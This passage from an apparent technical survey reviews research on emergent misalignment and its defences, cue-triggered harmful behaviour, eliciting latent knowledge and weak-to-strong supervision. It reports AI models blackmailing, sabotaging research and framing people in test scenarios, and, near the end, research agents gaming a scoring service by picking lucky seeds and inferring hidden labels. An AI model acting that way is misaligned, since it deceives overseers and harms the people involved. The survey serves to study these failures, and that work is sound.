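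With λ = 0.1, the value Kaczér and colleagues used, the loss is lowest at p = 0.996 if q is one in a hundred, 0.69 if q is one in a million, and 0.48 if q is one in a billion. In the last case, a model that was almost certain of a different answer before fine-tuning would still prefer that answer afterward. The original model is probably very sure of what a plus sign means. The penalty depends on how unlikely a change is under the original model, so it can be larger for a harmless change than for a harmful one.

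Steering left the mathematics model worse than it was before training. With α = 1 instead of 5, it ended at 66.0%, having learned nothing. The evil vector probably spoiled the attempts the model was supposed to learn from.

Training a model on a narrow harmful habit may also be a misleading test. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that this test favours any method that limits generalization indiscriminately. They designed nine tasks whose training data displayed one trait that should carry over to new situations and one that should not. In one task, the data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model should learn to answer everything in French without becoming broadly harmful.

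For this comparison, they computed the KL penalty on neutral text, where it discourages French as well as harm. The penalty performed worst overall, even when they chose the best of three weights for each task. Steering and inoculation prompting offered better trade-offs. This reverses much of the advantage that the KL penalty appeared to have over inoculation prompting in Kaczér and colleagues' table.

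The effect of inoculation prompting also varies a lot between models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that one instruction describing a malicious, evil assistant substantially lowered misalignment in three settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a fall in misalignment from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger drop than in the 7B model above. The method requires the model to act out the instruction, which some models refuse to do or aren't capable of doing.

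### Harm that appears only with a cue

A model that does well on general questions may still have learned a third rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual questions, with and without an instruction to answer in a template that looks like Python code. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the template and 22.3% of the time with it.

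| Rule | Coding task | General question | General question in a code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Broad | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Conditional | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |

Ordinary conversations mixed into the training data contradict the broad rule, but they fit both the narrow rule and the conditional one, so adding them does not favor either of those two.

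The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. These models could pass the standard test and still give harmful answers to prompts that resembled code.

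The case for selected safe data is weaker because Kaczér and colleagues' general questions contained no legal cues. The 0.8% rate therefore does not rule out a model that becomes broadly harmful whenever a conversation touches on law.

Dubiński and colleagues found that, after inoculation prompting, instructions similar in form to the training instruction could bring the harmful behaviour back, even if they had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on answers with written reasoning, reduced the problem without removing it.

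Riché and colleagues tried to avoid such cues by replacing the instruction with an adapter, a small set of additional weights, trained to produce the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, attached it while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded it. On average, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting, and in three tests they found no new cues that triggered harm. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the protection came from what the trained adapter had learned. The trained adapter also weakened the desired trait somewhat, and the uncertainty in the averages is large.

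### Penalising a few internal features

The activation-distance penalty applied to all activations in the layers it measured. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) instead penalise changes in a small set of features that they had linked to misalignment by experiment. The features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their main experiments used layer 20 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

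Even a small autoencoder of this kind has over 60,000 features, so they narrowed the list in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice until it was broadly misaligned. On 44 test prompts, they compared the average activation of each feature in this model and in the original, and kept the features that had risen or fallen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, to see if it caused harmful answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned model's, to see if it prevented them. For features that had fallen, they reversed the signs.
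3. They varied the strength of each intervention and ranked the features by the largest effect they could get while keeping incoherent answers below a limit, such as 10%.

This left 20 features. Let K⁺ be those that rose with misalignment and K⁻ those that fell. If z_k is the activation of feature k in the model being trained and z_k⁰ its activation in the original, the auxiliary loss is the average over the words of the training answers of

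Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)² over K⁺, plus Σ max(0, z_k⁰ − z_k)² over K⁻.

A feature in K⁺ that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.09 to the penalty, but one that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 adds nothing. The model can therefore move these features in the safe direction, or change in any other respect, without penalty.

With λ = 0, training on bad financial advice made 40% of the answers on a separate test set misaligned. With λ = 1,000 the rate was 21%, and with λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the twentieth kept incoherence close to its usual level, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

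Penalising the same 20 features also worked when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained models on other kinds of harmful data, such as bad health advice and vulnerable code. Averaged over six domains, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% at λ = 13,000 and by up to about 95% at higher values. At λ = 13,000, it raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the narrow task by 4%. This was a better trade-off than a KL penalty, steering or inoculation prompting achieved, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test selected safe data. Penalising random features did not help, which supports the three-step search.

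The method needs no disambiguating data in its training loss, but finding the features requires a misaligned model and prompts on which broad and narrow misalignment look different. Because the features transfer between domains, developers can reduce this work by reusing features found with one dataset to protect against misalignment from another.

### How the misalignment came back

All these results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a large λ. They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, the layers after the twentieth might have learned to produce harmful answers without them, or the earlier layers might have come to use other directions for the same purpose.

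The autoencoder still described the activations accurately, which is weak evidence against a change of meaning. Misalignment also returned when they froze the later layers, so changes to those layers were not necessary for it. Then, as the misaligned model produced each word, they replaced its activations at layer 20 with the original model's. The harmful answers disappeared, so whatever caused them was already present at that layer.

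The researchers repeated the search for features on this model and found new ones in the same layer that could cause or prevent misalignment. Penalising both the old and the new features kept misalignment lower during long training. Most likely, therefore, the earlier layers had moved the computation into directions that the penalty did not cover. Yunis's image networks may have bypassed blocked directions in a similar way.

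The penalty alone does not push the model to find such a route, but the main loss does if broad misalignment helps it fit the narrow data.

### Removing directions during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes the chosen directions completely while the model learns. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe this as projecting them out of the activations. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, the projection is

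h ← h − VVᵀh.

For a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and activations h = (2, 1), the part of h along v has length 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. Gradients pass back through the same projection, so they provide no training signal to use the removed directions at that point in the network.

The projection is applied only during fine-tuning, so it does not erase what the model already knew. In the two-feature model, suppose the pretrained model starts with w₂ = 0.3 and the designer deletes x₂ during fine-tuning. Training sets w₁ to 1, but w₂ receives no gradient and stays at 0.3. When x₂ is restored after fine-tuning, the output is x₁ + 0.3x₂. The method prevents fine-tuning from strengthening a concept, which is enough if the original model behaves well.

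To find the directions, kh4dien and colleagues either used a sparse autoencoder or looked for the main directions in which activations differed between a fine-tuned model and the original. People then read texts that strongly activated each direction and chose the directions that seemed related to misalignment, such as those that responded to crime, violence or secrets. This method used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic prompts, so it required no examples of the harmful generalization.

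Concept ablation fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a 32B Qwen model and 6 in a 24B Mistral model when the models were trained on insecure code. The conference version of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports a tenfold reduction overall, with no loss of performance on the training task. Models trained on fewer examples instead were more misaligned than models trained with the method that had the same tendency to write insecure code. Ablating directions chosen by people worked better than ablating random directions or the largest ones.

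The method's other two tests are closer to the earlier cases in which a shortcut is always right during training. In one, a model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but in every training example the correct pronoun also matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sports and grammar. The model was supposed to answer one and ignore the other, but both questions had the same correct choice throughout training. The test data reversed these relationships.

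Ordinary fine-tuning usually led to the wrong rule. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, an earlier version of the work, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) report that removing autoencoder features eliminated the model's reliance on the gender stereotype. The method also succeeded in 10 of 16 combinations of multiple-choice topics. One difficult combination paired a question about verb agreement with one about pronouns, and the researchers could not find features that separated these related ideas.

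These successes required no training example on which the rules disagreed, but someone had to know that gender, or sports, was the wrong feature to use, and a direction had to represent that feature separately from the intended concept. Deleting x₂ requires the same knowledge, but here someone also had to locate the counterpart of x₂ inside the network.

### Hard and soft versions of one idea

Concept ablation and BLOCK-EM both identify directions linked to the unintended rule and aim to stop fine-tuning from relying on them. Ablation sets the activations along those directions to zero, while BLOCK-EM leaves them at their original level and penalises movement towards misalignment. Like deleting x₂, ablation also discards any useful information in those directions during training. The training data can outweigh BLOCK-EM's penalty, just as it can outweigh a penalty on x₂.

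Neither version fully prevents a model from learning the unintended rule. kh4dien and colleagues warn that the subspaces they remove may be "leaky", as concept bottlenecks are, so a model could still use the concept in another way. Even if the concept were completely excluded, the model could learn other unintended rules that nobody had thought to block. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues expect training on examples of good behaviour to work better than ablation, which they recommend when such data are unavailable.

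No experiment has compared the two methods directly. On Riché and colleagues' nine tasks, ablation gave a worse average trade-off than steering or inoculation prompting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that ablation's strong results come from only two models, and that using it with autoencoders requires training one for each model and having people interpret the features.

Removing a direction during training and adding it both reduce misalignment, possibly because each leaves the weights learning less along that direction. In the calculation for steering, adding 0.8 left the weights only 0.2 to learn. Removing the direction makes the gradient along it zero, so the weights learn nothing along it. Subtracting 0.5, however, would force them to learn 1.5. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises results that fit this account. Removing a persona direction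 during fine-tuning of a small adapter lowered broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%. In a different experiment, with one training run per condition, steering a 7B model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%.

### Doubts about the measurements

The misalignment rates in these studies depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and applied it to eight models and thirteen datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. A defence that lowers the overall rate might therefore leave one kind of harm unchanged.

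Their results are also evidence that the effect is real, since control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost none of it. The benchmark excludes questions from the training domain and measures loss of ability separately, so neither bad advice on the trained subject nor general incompetence can explain the change.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overestimate how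 robust the phenomenon is. Defences that add safe data could have a similar problem, since a model could respond to the length or style of that data instead of its content.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* proposes stopping training early as a simple defence that needs no knowledge of a model's internals. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment rises as the training loss falls, but it also means the model learns less. Under adversarial prompts, the protection varied between models. DeepSeek-V3.1, stopped early, did about as well as a version trained on secure code, while Qwen3-235B, also stopped early, did about as badly as its fully trained version.

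### Training data that teach the reasons

Developers also face the opposite problem, in which good behaviour generalizes too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested models in fictional situations where a model could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases.

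Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 situations similar to the test, in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The rate of unethical choices fell only to 15%. When they trained it on new answers that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant acted correctly in both sets of answers, but a model could fit the first set by learning to decline whenever a situation resembled the test. The explanations made a more general rule easier to learn.

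Training on the better data, which used situations like the test, lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. In another dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The assistant never had to act in these conversations, but training on them produced the same improvement on the test as the test-like data, with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also misbehaved least on an older version of the audit.

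Claude had rewritten each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no training. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts did not resemble the test.

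Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, where Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic had changed many parts of its training, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one method. The company also says its audits cannot yet rule out that a model would take catastrophic action in other circumstances.

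In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on texts about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which texts they had been trained on first. The earlier texts thus supplied the inductive bias that determined the values.

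## Reporting the truth or reporting what a human would believe

A model trained to answer questions might report what it has worked out about the world, or it might predict what a human evaluator would say. The two rules give the same answer whenever the evaluator is right, which includes every question that people can label reliably enough to use in training. They may differ on questions whose answers nobody can check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to make training select the first rule.

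### The guarded diamond

In one example, a vault protects a diamond. A network called the *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. An AI system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor can predict the resulting footage only if it represents the tampering somewhere in its internal activity.

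To extract this information, the designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases that people can label with confidence. One reporter that fits the labels is the *direct translator*, which finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. Another is the *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude.

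| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly gone | No | No |
| Diamond gone, picture in front of the camera | No | Yes |

If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, so that the two reporters fit equally well.

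Disambiguating data would have to show tampering that fools observers but that someone can still label correctly. For example, a person could tamper with the vault and then label what happened. A simulator of ordinary observers would get some of these cases wrong, but a simulator of an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a human could devise, would not. The ideal-observer simulator would still give wrong answers about tampering that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor may have learned things that such assistants could not discover with reasonable resources. They conclude that better data would not be enough and turn to auxiliary losses.

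### Penalties and their counterexamples

The analysis of these losses assumes that the predictor and the human each model the world as a network of linked variables. *Inference* means working out the likely values of the unknown variables from the known ones.

A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only when the translator is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a complete model of how people understand the world, while the translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept. But that specification can be longer than the simulator if the predictor is very large. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits to describe, and the translator takes 200,000 when the predictor represents solid objects. If a larger predictor represents only atoms or fields, finding the diamond among its variables might take three million bits. The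 simulator still takes a million, because its length depends only on the human's model. The penalty is then higher for the translator, so no value of λ favours it.

A penalty on computation time relies on a similar difference. The simulator has to do inference in the human's whole model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer could require combining a huge number of them. If the training questions require only easy inference, simulating the human could be faster.

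Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive. Hard inference problems would give the translator an advantage, because it can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to repeat it. But it is difficult to find training questions that are hard enough to slow the simulator down and that the translator can still answer. An encrypted message, for instance, might be too hard for both.

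Another penalty discourages the reporter from relying on variables that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes last, whereas the translator can use earlier variables. The designers could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation the predictor must do to produce the variables the reporter reads. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating all of the predictor's work.

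In the counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore finish sooner by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut lowers the penalty but gives the wrong answer when the robber succeeds.

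Two further penalties face similar objections. A human simulator works with any predictor that outputs footage, while a translator works only with the predictor it was trained on, so the designers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This check adds little to the simulator if the predictor is simple to describe. The designers could also penalise inconsistency, such as reporting obvious tampering but not hidden tampering in a nearly identical case. A reporter could learn to give answers that would pass a human's consistency checks, which might take less computation than translating.

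### What a counterexample establishes

Each counterexample describes a possible, though not necessarily likely, predictor for which the penalty would select the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they want a method that keeps working as models become more capable, including when people can no longer notice its failures. They trained no reporters and did not estimate how often real networks resemble their cases. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

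The counterexamples therefore show that these penalties come without a guarantee, not that they would fail in practice. The failures in the earlier cases, by contrast, were observed in experiments. For example, when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several passes, misalignment returned despite their penalty. That result applies directly only to the models and settings they tested. A successful experiment would have the same limit, and it would not remove the worst-case objection.

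### A reporter too limited to simulate a person

Instead of penalising the human simulator, designers can make the reporter too limited to compute it. A *linear probe* takes the activations φ at one layer of a network and outputs

p = σ(θ·φ + b),

where θ and b are learned and the network's own weights stay fixed. A weighted sum cannot carry out human reasoning, so a probe cannot simulate a person from the footage. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives a similar reason for using linear probes in general. They are more likely to rely on information that is explicit in the activations, while a more complex probe might construct the answer itself. The drawback is that a linear probe can miss information the network encodes in a more complicated way.

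This restriction prevents the probe from simulating what a person would believe, but the network may already have done so, because predicting human text often requires predicting what people believe. Suppose one activation, x₁, represents whether the diamond is in the vault, and another, x₂, represents whether a person would think so. The probe can then read x₂ even though it can't compute it. This makes the probe the two-feature model, and the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training labels.

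### Consistency as a sign of truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth without any labels, so that a probe could not copy the labellers' mistakes. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each yes/no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that these statements are true, the loss for the question is

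(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Two probabilities of 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of them toward zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while with both at 0.5 it is 0.25. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activations, and did the same for the "No" statements. This keeps the probe from simply detecting the last word.

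Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were not misled, so UnifiedQA is the main test of whether CCS can recover the truth when a model does not output it.

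*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss does not favour the truth over other features. Let h assign 0 or 1 to each question in any way, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss is therefore zero whether h is the truth, a person's opinion or a series of coin flips.

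Like the counterexamples for the diamond, this proof shows that wrong solutions exist, not that training will find them. A linear probe may not be able to express an arbitrary h. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, many of them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly, and only a probe's random initialisation determined whether it did so.

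In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies while classifying other topics well.

These failures were measured, but it is less clear what the probes detected. Farquhar and colleagues note that when Alice states an opinion, a probe might detect only whether her word matches the proposed answer. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the models did represent the truth. The researchers expect stricter consistency requirements to have the same problem, because a simulated person's beliefs can also be consistent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing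 of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair CCS, makes the related point that after its normalisation removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, the next most prominent may not be truth either.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which a model's output differs from the truth in a known way. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, making 96 models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice but makes systematic errors when it contains the name Bob, such as accepting a sum only when its first digit is one too high.

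The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice, where the rules "what is true" and "what the model will output" give the same labels, and tested how well the probes generalized to prompts with Bob. In the hardest test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones.

Results are given as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

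Here the floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance.

| Probe | Training questions | PGR on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, pairs of statements | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Supervised, question only | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
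| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

When the questions were not restricted by difficulty, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap. Most probes therefore generalized towards the truth rather than the model's output, although nothing in their training data separated the two. CCS did much worse when its training set included Bob's prompts, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true". Much of its success in the easier condition seems to have come from training only where the model was reliable.

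Probes on middle layers tracked the truth most dependably, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's on held-out questions of the type used in training. This is close to the proposed penalty on later variables. It worked on these models, although the careful robber defeats that penalty in principle.

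The test may be easier than the real problem. The fine-tuning usually made only small changes to the weights, which may have left the original representation of the truth intact. Bob's errors also follow simple rules, unlike the beliefs of a person watching a vault. The researchers also trained an anomaly detector on the probes' outputs for Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a ranking score of 0.95. Such a detector can flag an unreliable answer but does not supply the correct one.

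*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) applies supervised probes to the more ordinary task of judging text with language models. The probes were more accurate than the models' written judgments.

### A loss that lets the student disagree

Whereas probes leave the model unchanged, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the whole model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. The student could learn the task or learn to imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. Imitation fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

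"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) to measure how well a large model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. PGR compares the student's accuracy with the supervisor's accuracy and with the accuracy the large model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the large model reaches 85% with correct labels, a student with 75% accuracy has recovered (75 − 60)/(85 − 60), or 60% of the gap.

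Their auxiliary *confidence loss* rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. Let f be the student's probability that an answer is correct, and f_w the supervisor's. Let f̂ be the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and let CE be the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The total is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂).

Dividing by 1 − α gives the familiar form with λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.75 corresponds to λ = 3. The two terms also combine into a single cross-entropy loss with the target

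(1 − α)f_w + αf̂.

Suppose an answer is correct, but the supervisor gives it a probability of only 0.3. The table shows the student's training target, assuming a rounding threshold of 0.5.

| Student's current probability | Target, α = 0 | Target, α = 0.5 | Target, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

Without the added term, training pulls a student that was right towards the supervisor's mistake. With α = 0.75, that student becomes slightly more confident in the right answer. A student that already leaned the wrong way becomes more wrong. The loss therefore contains no information about the truth, and it helps only when the student's own predictions are better than the supervisor's.

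Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training so that the student could learn the task first. They also set the rounding threshold so that half the predictions in each batch became 1, which relies on knowing that the two classes are equally common.

### Where the confidence loss helped

They tested the loss on 22 language tasks with models from the GPT-4 family. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on some datasets it helped little or lowered accuracy. For chess puzzles, the best method was instead a chain of models of increasing size, each training the next. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap. The best method there was extra training on the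 conversations without the preference labels.

The confidence loss made students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as intended. Weight decay, dropout and restricting fine-tuning to a small adapter did not significantly improve the results. This fits the earlier results for penalties that do not distinguish between the rules.

Another experiment resembles Kirichenko and colleagues' work on Waterbirds. A linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original large model. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, so the flawed supervision had made the intended answer easier to read from the network. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%.

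Later studies found smaller effects from the confidence loss in other models. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), it raised PGR from 0.42 to 0.51 with a 1.4-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7.7-billion-parameter student. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement in GPT-2 models, with a lower α of 0.2. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why such a loss can help. For regression, it relates the student's gain over its supervisor to how much the two disagree.

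The setup also differs from human supervision because the large models had not been trained to predict what small models would say, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. Burns and colleagues warn that imitation may therefore be a bigger problem than their results suggest. If a student most readily predicts what a person would say, the confidence loss would reinforce the human simulator, as in the second row of the table.

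### Weak-to-strong methods in 2025 and 2026

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the weak and strong models were closer in size, whereas the confidence loss helped more when the gap was larger.

The best published results now come from methods that AI agents devised. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which a model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion on predicting which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

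One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, reused CCS. It gave more weight to training examples on which a CCS probe agreed with the weak supervisor, then rewarded the student for confident predictions that stayed consistent when the two responses were swapped. Farquhar and colleagues proved that consistency alone cannot identify the truth, but here the weak labels supplied information about which consistent feature to use.

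The agents' best method also worked on new datasets of mathematics and code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's initial predictions were much weaker. When Wen and colleagues tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, it produced an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's own judgments well enough.

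The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and some chose random seeds that happened to score well. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the effect on the score. On the code dataset, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. The tests on new datasets are therefore better evidence for the methods than the 0.97.

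Even an honest search of this kind chooses between methods using a score computed from correct labels, so the labeled data acts as a generalization set. In the vault example, nobody could compute that score on the cases that matter, where the tampering fools every human observer. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike failures such as deception and jailbreaks, which have public benchmarks.
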